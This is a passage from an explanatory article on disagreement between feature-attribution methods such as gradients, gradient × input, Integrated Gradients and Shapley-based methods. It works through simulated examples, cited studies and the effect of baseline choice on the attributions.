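In a follow-up study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to choosing between sets of mathematical properties. But users who know what they want to find out can often choose on that basis. For example, someone who wants to know the effect of a small increase should use the slope, whichever properties they prefer.

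### Four groups of methods

As mentioned earlier, Koenen and Wright attribute much of this disagreement to methods measuring different effects. They reproduced it on the same criminal-justice data and sorted the methods into four groups. Their simulated data show how the groups differ:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

The features average 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4, and X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2. If a network has learned the formula exactly, a method from each group gives these attributions for the input (−0.5, 1.5, −0.4, 0):

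| Group | Example | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient | +1 | +1 | −0.8 | +1 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients from the averages | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.84 | −0.4 |

The last three groups all measure or estimate contrasts, but with different baselines. With the fixed reference of X₃ = 0, the contrast is positive because Y is higher at −0.4 than at 0. With the average of X₃, which is 0.5, the contrast is slightly negative because Y is slightly higher at 0.5 than at −0.4. Expected gradients compares −0.4 with the whole range of X₃, where X₃² averages 1, so the contrast is much more negative.

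Koenen and Wright then tested the methods in larger simulations. In one, they generated 12 features with known effects, trained 200 networks, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true contributions across 1,000 examples. The reference-based and Shapley-based methods had high correlations throughout. Gradient × input did well when the effects were linear but worse when they were curved. For continuous features, the gradient's correlations varied widely around zero.

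This result was almost inevitable for the gradient because a linear effect has the same slope in every example, while its contribution changes with the feature's value. The researchers had already chosen the contrast reading when they used contributions as the correct answers.

Another simulation tested how well the size of the attributions identified the features that the model uses, with only 10 of 20 features affecting the outcome. The gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and for categories. Methods with a single average baseline did clearly worse, because an important feature gets almost no attribution in examples where its value is near the average. The methods therefore ranked in the opposite order from the earlier simulation, where the task was to measure contributions.

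Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". This fits the last three groups, but it can't explain the difference between a slope and a contrast, because a slope has no baseline. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts attributions by a constant, which can reverse their signs without affecting the correlations Koenen and Wright report. Their simulated features were also independent and didn't interact, which removes two common causes of disagreement between methods that measure contrasts.

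### Disagreements within one reading

*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations disagree only if they describe the same kind of influence on the same kind of model behaviour, and differ in how they handle missing features or interactions. A slope and a contrast are different quantities, so a difference between them would not count as disagreement.

Methods can still disagree under this stricter approach, for example by dividing a joint effect differently. Cai and colleagues give the example of a score (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The score is 0 at both points, and Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. Occlusion gives each −1, because setting either one back to 0 while the other stays at 1 raises the score to 1. Both answers are correct contrasts, but Integrated Gradients moves the features together, while occlusion moves them separately.

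Dependence between features also causes disagreement. *GRANITE* shows that this can happen even for a feature that enters the model linearly, without any interactions. For example, versions of SHAP differ in whether they credit a feature for the information it carries about other features.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, emphasises that a single method can also give conflicting attributions when its settings change. On a test of pixel rankings in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input, using the same model and 500 photographs each time. Similarly, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, can give a feature opposite signs if the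 slope changes nearby.

Most of these differences come from choices that a researcher can report, not from errors in either method. Conflicting results indicate an error only when the methods should produce the same number, as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients should when both use a baseline of zero. In the earlier example of 4x − x² at x = 3, they gave −6 and +3, and only the second was correct.
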